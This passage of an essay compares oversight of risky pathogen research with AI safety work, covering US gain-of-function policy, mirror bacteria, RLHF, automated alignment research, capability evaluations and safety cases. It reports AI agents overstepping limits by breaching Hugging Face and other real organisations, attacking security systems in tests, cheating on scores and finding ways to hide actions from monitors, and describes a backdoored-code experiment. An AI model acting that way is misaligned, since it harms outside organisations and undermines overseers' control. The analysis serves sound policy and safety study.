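By the usual count, the panel reviewed only three projects in its first five years. It allowed Kawaoka's and Fouchier's work to continue, and the public learned of the approval from a news report in 2019. HHS did not publish the panel members' names.

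So few reviews could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that NIH rarely referred a project. The staff who decided whether a project needed independent review worked for the agency funding it. For example, NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, China, through an American non-profit. NIH staff judged that the work fell outside the framework, so the panel never saw it. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than expected and that the non-profit had not reported this promptly. The viruses in those experiments could not have become the one that causes COVID-19, because they were too distantly related to it.

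The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduces a *Science* report, attributes the change to the pandemic and concern about the Wuhan studies. The new rules would require special reviews for more research, although they were narrower than those proposed the year before. Universities would review a wider range of dual-use work, and the funding department would also review the experiments most likely to create a pandemic pathogen.

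Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance, but regretted that the government would not tell the public much about the risky projects it considered. At a national workshop that October, however, university biosafety officers and research administrators expressed serious doubts about whether the policy was clear and whether they could implement it.

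The policy would have applied to every federal agency that funded such work. NIH mattered most because it funded most of that work, as COGR, an association of American research institutions, pointed out. This helps explain why funding terms have more force in virology than in climate cooling, where a company like Stardust can raise money from private investors.

### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

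NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that Lipsitch cautiously supported tighter rules, while several other experts thought the order was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies.

The replacement took 441 days, and the suspension continued after it was issued. Under NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects had to wait until agencies issued guidance and set up a review board. The policy set deadlines of mid-October for the board and mid-November for the guidance. On that schedule, a project suspended in July 2025 would wait about 16 months before officials began deciding whether it was dangerous.

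### The policy of July 2026

The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and released it on 28 July. The policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

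Research is prohibited if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, and it must be work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
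3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy applies to any biological agent, including bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins, whereas earlier policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens. Its definition covers consequences for health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. These can include an information hazard, meaning knowledge that would help somebody cause harm, so the definition covers both accidents and misuse.

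A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes and have such consequences. The government may fund it after a review. Officials count an outcome as potential if experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They exclude outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The boundary between banned research and research that needs review depends on what counts as a substantial risk, which the policy does not define. If experts gave an experiment a one in ten chance of making a virus more transmissible, one reviewer might call that risk substantial and another only non-trivial. A footnote also asks reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harms, so even the seemingly absolute prohibition leaves room for judgement. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere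 from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the work falls into either category and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five specialists at the institution make an initial assessment of the risks and benefits. The committee's members must have no conflicts of interest.
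3. If an agency is considering the proposal, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. A single board for the whole federal government reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

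The most important step is still the first, in which researchers assess the risk of their own proposals. Agencies must check researchers' answers when they consider a proposal, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. This improves on the 2017 framework, under which projects received no outside review unless NIH staff referred them. But a busy official may easily miss a researcher's honest misjudgment of the risk.

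The funding agencies set up the board and government officials can sit on it, though the policy describes it as an independent third party. Its members must be free of conflicts of interest. Unlike the HHS panel, the board will publish its members' names and report on its recommendations every year. An agency can't fund potentially dangerous gain-of-function research without the board's review, so a slow board can stop a project without rejecting it. In a declared emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, agencies can ask for a decision within 30 days.

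If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition after it has begun, the researcher must stop it immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. This rule relies on scientists to report results that could end their own projects, which is one reason the penalties are severe.

If a researcher or institution breaks the rules, the government can cancel their funding and bar them from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Researchers can also face these penalties for failing to recognise and report dangerous work they didn't intend to do. Every contract or grant must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), this could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government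 recover three times its losses from people who lie to get its money, and a colleague who exposes the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what is recovered.

### Private money and computer models

The policy does not ban privately funded research. A university that takes federal life sciences money must look for potential and prohibited gain-of-function work funded from other sources, and report it to its main federal funder every year. The government strongly encourages the university to stop the prohibited work. An institution that receives no federal money does not have to report, though ignoring the policy may make it ineligible for federal money later.

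The reporting duty closes a gap that became obvious in 2022, when scientists at Boston University made a hybrid of two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. NIH asked why nobody had consulted it, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. Under the new policy the university would have to report such work if it fell into either category, but federal officials could still do little to prevent it.

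The government concedes that stopping all American research of this kind would require new legislation. In a 2025 order, Trump asked for a strategy on privately funded work, and the 2026 policy leaves the options for a working group to explore. A company that has its own laboratory and doesn't seek federal grants can therefore continue this research much as before.

Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Scientists can use software to design new forms of biological agents, and the policy applies only when somebody proposes to make them. The White House will convene a group to monitor this work but, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes, did not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects. The exemption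 protects much harmless research, but it also means the rules on physical experiments won't stop somebody from publishing a dangerous design.

### Microbiologists and the policy's supporters

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argues that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research, but he saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards.

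The complaint about breadth is reasonable. A study of whether a flu strain could escape a vaccine might fall under the second outcome, and vaccine makers want to know the answer. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* also reports that NIH had terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, though judges ordered some of the cuts reversed. A young scientist who has seen colleagues lose grants may avoid any project an official could call dangerous, even if the board would have approved it.

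Some critics doubt a new board is needed. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap it would fill. One possible answer is that the 2017 framework reviewed three projects in five years, which makes it hard to tell whether the system worked.

The government's case is mainly about clarity and accountability. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies, presents the policy as one clear standard that replaces several complicated and subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but whether a risk is substantial or a consequence significant is still a subjective judgement. A list of pathogens had gaps, but scientists could check in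 advance whether the pathogens they studied were on it.

Supporters outside government make a stronger argument about benefits. Wain-Hobson distinguishes dangerous viruses that already exist in nature, which he thinks scientists have a duty to study, from viruses that scientists make more dangerous. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, he says, scientists could reassure the public because they had studied the natural virus and knew that it did not pass easily between people. He challenges defenders of research that makes viruses more dangerous to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine it has helped develop.

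Wain-Hobson was replying to Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who had argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that to detect, prevent and treat pandemic diseases, scientists need to know how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent. He thinks they confuse gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind. The distinction works well for the ferret experiments, but less well for a policy that also covers changes to the species an agent can infect or the drugs it resists.

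The ferret experiments probably improved surveillance somewhat, as their defenders usually claim. When H5N1 spread through American dairy herds from 2024, scientists checked samples for genetic changes linked to infection in mammals, some of which laboratory studies had helped to identify. But scientists can also learn about such changes by comparing viruses from infected birds, animals and people, without creating new viruses. A change that matters in one strain may matter less in another. It is difficult to show that the experiments saved anyone's life, and they carried a risk that scientists cannot estimate to within a factor of 100,000.

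### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves. The amino acids in proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 scientists who had studied the question thought it was at least a decade away.

Some scientists had wanted to make a mirror cell. It might help explain how life began, and mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had US government funding to work towards a mirror cell. She and others then consulted immunologists and ecologists about what would happen if one escaped.

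The answers alarmed them. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala and two Nobel laureates, set out these concerns in *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would be safe, and asked funders to make clear that they would not support attempts to create them. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

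Adamala gave up the project. These researchers asked funders to close off a line of work they had started, whereas Jamieson had feared that researchers would act as an interest group for their own technology. It probably helped that they had little to lose, since no company was selling a mirror cell and people who build synthetic cells can go on building ordinary ones.

In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. At conferences in Paris and Manchester that year, scientists found it easier to agree that nobody should make a mirror organism than to decide where research should stop before that point. The limit was harder to set because drug developers want some of the components a mirror cell would need. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror molecules, argued that mirror organisms were a distant prospect and should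 not be a reason to restrict useful chemistry.

The American policy of July 2026 goes beyond advice and bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which a footnote includes in the first of the policy's seven outcomes. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, calls this excellent and in line with the views of many who signed the *Science* article. The footnote is awkwardly placed, since a mirror organism would be new and not an enhanced version of an existing one. It also doesn't settle the argument about components. A reviewer could treat work on them as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, but only if experts saw a non-trivial chance that it would lead to an organism. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work.

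### Refusing early and pausing late

Funders refused to support work on mirror organisms before anyone could make one, whereas the 2014 pause came after scientists had made the viruses and published the methods. The pause interrupted careers and some research on a disease that was killing patients. It also required ten exemptions, and two of the laboratories at the centre of the dispute eventually resumed their work. Refusing to fund mirror organisms disrupted very little by comparison, and nobody had to inspect existing stocks or argue about who could read a paper.

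The weakness of early refusal, which Collingridge identified, is that people know least at the beginning. The case against mirror bacteria rests on what scientists know about immune systems and chemistry, and nobody has tested it on an actual mirror bacterium. With most technologies, this would be a good reason to do a small experiment first, but here the decisive experiment would create the organism. If the warnings are right, a single escape could be irreversible. Waiting for better evidence before refusing is therefore much riskier than it is for SAI, where a kilogram of particles falls out of the air.

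But if funders refused everything that sounded alarming, they would block useful research. In 1974 many scientists had serious fears about recombinant DNA, most of which proved exaggerated. If funders had permanently refused to support the field, patients might not have had human insulin made by bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982. The Asilomar moratorium did much less damage than a permanent refusal would have, because it was narrow and its organisers had already planned a meeting to reconsider it.

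A funder can also make a late pause less disruptive by agreeing on it in advance. Scientists in 2014 had no reason to expect their grants to stop, and neither did many of those whose projects NIH suspended in 2025. The 2026 policy's rule about stopping partway through a project gives researchers clearer warning, and a funder could also provide money to pay staff and secure samples while reviewers decide. That would make scientists less afraid to report a surprising result.

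There is no established process for reconsidering limits on mirror-organism research. The scientists who wrote in *Science* would accept compelling evidence of safety but did not say who should judge it. The American policy requires officials to review all its provisions at least every four years, which gives them a chance to consider the evidence, but other funders have no such schedule.

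## How AI safety research slides into use

An AI company can sell the model it tests safety techniques on, and can build a technique into its products as soon as it works. A virologist's employer has little reason to want an altered flu virus outside the laboratory, because nobody sells one. AI safety research turns into use in three main ways. A safety technique may improve a product, a tool for safety work may also speed up development, and a test may affect people outside the company before anyone has decided to deploy anything.

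### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program scores each of a system's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well for chess, where the rules determine who won, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful and honest answer. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* starts from this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the results instead of a program. Liu (2023), in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, identifies this human teacher as the difference from traditional reinforcement learning.

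For a chatbot, the process usually has four steps:

1. The developer trains a language model on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. The model writes fluently but may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common online.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
3. The model produces several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer.
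4. The developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives answer A a score of a and answer B a score of b, its predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. In the last step, the developer also subtracts a penalty from the reward if the model's answers drift too far from those it gave after step 2. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange answers that score well but that people would dislike.

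Safety researchers did much of the work that made training AI systems on human feedback practical. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, was interested in alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. He thought the simplest plausible approach was to have people rate a system's actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people cannot always judge an action's consequences, and a capable system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But most researchers he talked to thought even the simple version was impractical, so they had little interest in fixing its deeper problems. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better.

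Christiano's team then moved on to language models and refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to products, and their work grew into a separate team. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF. Analysts estimated that two months later ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users.

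In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls RLHF "key to training early AI assistants". He gives it as an example of how progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with progress in AI generally.

The same method can serve purposes that have little to do with safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up clicks, and it later said its changes had weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

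Critics of RLHF argue that it made language models pleasant and predictable enough to sell, and that the revenue then paid for more powerful models whose risks nobody knew how to control. Few people object to the technique itself.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

In early 2023 Christiano defended his work against this criticism, arguing that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' revenue because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He argued that somebody else would almost certainly have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thought that safety researchers' accidental contribution to the field's progress should usually be small, because they make up a small share of the field and are not trying to speed it up.

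Holding the technique back might not have helped much either. In Christiano's view, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they realised their mistake. Researchers would also have lacked a basic method from which to develop better ones. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

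One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Their estimates were closer than this suggests. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. He estimated that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. If half of the critic's figure was due to RLHF, the technique would account for four to eight weeks.

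It is hard to tell how much difference RLHF made to ChatGPT because OpenAI changed several things at once. ChatGPT was free, had a convenient chat window, and used a better underlying model than the original GPT-3. OpenAI had also sold two similar models, one trained to imitate good answers and the other trained with RLHF. Christiano said direct comparisons showed a real but modest difference between them. But a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answer than its average one, and such comparisons can easily miss the worst answer.

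In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. However, an outsider had only guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and others thought the company had simply trained the chatbot badly.

It is also hard to know who else would have developed RLHF. Anthropic used it early, but former OpenAI staff had founded the company. DeepMind described a chatbot trained with RLHF two months before ChatGPT appeared, but a senior researcher on that project had worked on the technique at OpenAI. These examples show that several companies wanted RLHF, but not that a company without safety researchers would have developed it as soon.

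Christiano's strongest point is that RLHF was too useful for developers to ignore indefinitely. But developing it sooner still leaves less time to prepare. The estimates in weeks also leave out the critic's larger worry, that ChatGPT drew more companies into the race and could make regulation harder.

Critics also feared that RLHF would hide problems by training models to look well behaved. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise use cruder fixes. His reply addresses this concern better for researchers than for customers, who see only the finished product and may trust it too much.

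### Research tools that work for any goal

Safety researchers also build tools that can be useful well beyond safety. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether AI models could speed up alignment research as they already did the development of new models. That August, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and the disclosure of private information.

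Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe five agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools, working on one problem at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another AI system checked the code for cheating, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores before trying again. They continued for up to 48 hours.

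The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent, whereas an arithmetic mean would give 50 per cent.

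The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. But in Anthropic's comparison of the best methods, Claude's did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

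Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between the human researchers and the agents. The humans had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

Anthropic then tried the approach on a commercial model. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and it tested for only a few kinds of lost ability. Its monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

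Little in this system is specific to safety. The agents try to raise a score, and somebody could replace the deception benchmarks with programming tests. Anthropic published the code so that others could align their own models, but they could also adapt it for other purposes. Large AI companies probably gain little from the code, because they already use agents in development. But cheaper alignment training would help a company release a new model sooner.

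Agents may even help development more than safety, because they need something to measure. Programming and mathematics have many tests with clear answers, but some of the hardest alignment problems do not, such as whether a model would still behave well if it believed nobody was watching. Pachocki says that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

OpenAI's tool began on the development side. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much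 work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities.

OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. This gives safety funders a reason to want one, but they could not easily fund the automated safety researcher without also funding the automated AI researcher.

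Separating the two kinds of work completely would also harm safety research. Pachocki's other example of intertwined progress is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It became possible because developers who wanted more capable models had built ones that reason this way. Pachocki warns that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this monitoring as models improve.

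### Testing for dangerous abilities

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers choose a threat, such as a cyberattack, and give the model tasks that resemble it. They provide suitable tools and may switch off the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses a task might still be able to do it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, finds that companies' policies call for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities. The policies also set conditions for halting development if a company's protections are inadequate.

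OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a Critical level of cyberattack capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level, and it tightened security around the model.

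More testing confirmed the result, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). During the tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in real software, and OpenAI began reporting flaws to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers fixed the flaws, OpenAI held knowledge that an attacker would want.

Some researchers train models to misbehave to test whether safety methods can detect or correct the problem. In a 2024 experiment led by Anthropic, models learned to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. If researchers had waited for a similar fault to appear by accident, they might not have recognised it.

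Both kinds of work resemble gain-of-function research. Scientists produce or bring out something dangerous to prepare for it, and their published methods could help someone misuse it. The work can also go wrong in unexpected ways. In 2025 researchers reported that training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

But the comparison with virology fails in several ways. The ferret experiments created altered viruses that would not otherwise have existed, while an evaluation mostly reveals abilities that a model already has. The developer also usually means to sell the model anyway. If AI companies stopped evaluating their models, the dangerous abilities would remain and the companies would know less about them.

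The comparison fits deliberately misbehaving models better, because researchers do create the fault. However, they can usually create it in a small model that is no more capable than those anyone can already download. They can also delete the model, while a virus that has infected people will keep spreading.

AI tests can be harder to contain than virus research in one respect. A virus escapes through accidents and careless work, but an AI agent with hacking tools can look for weaknesses in the system that holds it. The better the agent is at hacking, the less its testers can rely on that system to contain it.

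### The incidents of July 2026

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

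On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Neither company had meant its tests to reach real targets.

The research itself caused the harm, as it would if a virus escaped from a laboratory. The incidents did not involve the slide towards deployment that Jamieson feared. Nobody had to persuade anyone that the models were safe to use, and no interest group had to lobby for them.

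Separating research from deployment may even have made OpenAI less careful. Based on retrospective tests, the company believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and on reinforcement learning with its most advanced models, and did not cover every experiment in which models used tools.

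OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It gave models very hard tasks and opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack these systems in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but a test based on a known incident can miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

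Pachocki observes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did not try to manipulate people, but they ignored other limits that followed from the values OpenAI had tried to teach them. A model's good behaviour in one setting is therefore only weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

OpenAI's review of its models' past activity also found many other cases. By October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

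### Use inside the company

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or "applying it to certain real-world tasks". By this definition, a company deploys a model when its own engineers start using it for their work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research from internal deployment. In the research stage, the company trains and tests models in isolated environments. Internal deployment begins when employees use the models for practical work. But much of the practical work at an AI company is AI research. An engineer who asks an unreleased model to repair the code for the next training run is using it for practical work and also testing it.

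The usual tests for telling research from deployment are little help here. The engineer has two purposes, and the work runs on the company's own computers either way. Nobody pays for the repaired code, although it may lead to a more profitable model. The scale can also be very large, since OpenAI's agents were already doing more hours of work than its human researchers.

Rules that take effect when a company releases a model can therefore come too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, applies to models the company has released. It covers models deployed internally only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

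OpenAI now also monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and it introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider internal deployment. However, The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot study earlier in 2026. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

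### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to the problems of 2026 by suspending some of their work:

| Company | Work affected | Length of the pause or delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, after the July incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, according to its statement of 31 August |
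| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for new advanced models | Six weeks, reported on 1 December |

OpenAI attributed its summer pauses to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026.

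OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it improved its security, then had teams of agents try to break out. They found more weaknesses, including a previously unknown flaw in widely used open-source software, which OpenAI reported. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found no easy route to the internet that they could also conceal from its monitors.

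OpenAI's main pauses have ended. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it later held back the newer GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It is less clear when Anthropic resumed all its higher-risk training. Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations in the summer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its later six-week delay was unrelated to any security incident.

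These pauses are evidence against the strongest claims about institutional momentum, because the companies gave up time in a very competitive industry. OpenAI says the extra security caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. But the pauses were short and, unlike the US funding pause on gain-of-function research, let the people who wanted to continue the work decide when it was safe enough. OpenAI restarted training three weeks before announcing the restart on 23 October.

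Pausing one model can also barely reduce the total amount of work. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, its allocation of computing power to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models received 17.2 per cent more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI examined, and that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

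The restriction aimed to contain a particularly capable model, so this does not mean it failed. But a funder or government that wanted to slow AI development in general would have to limit total computing or specify how a company could use the freed computers. Some of that capacity could go to safety research, and OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first.

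### Safety cases before training continues

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to explain why a system is safe before anyone uses it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot cause a certain kind of harm, or that it could but reliable safeguards would prevent it. The developer would have to support each part of the argument with evidence.

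OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes moving this requirement to an earlier stage. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. OpenAI would like this documentation to become as rigorous as a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". Each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour, which makes AI models harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear reactors.

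The earlier deadline makes sense after the July incidents, because a safety case that a company finishes just before release cannot prevent harm during training or testing. It also means treating some AI research more like work with dangerous pathogens, where scientists need containment before they begin.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what the documentation would cover. Developers would check their training data and penalise models that exploit faults in a test. They would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which training must stop. They would keep records that nobody could alter and run a live monitoring system that can pause a model automatically.

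One of the proposals would protect chain-of-thought monitoring by hiding a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade its work. If those programs saw the reasoning, training might teach the model to write reassuring reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. By November, however, OpenAI said it had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal deployment or from there to public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

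A safety case could expose weak reasoning even if nobody outside the company read it, because the people who wrote it would have to state their assumptions. But they work for a company that wants the training to continue, so they might describe a serious gap as something to fix later. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

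InfoCom reports a related proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want companies to agree on capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds a limit. OpenAI favours setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. At the first limit, companies would have to show that their safeguards still let people monitor the model.

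Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published results for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

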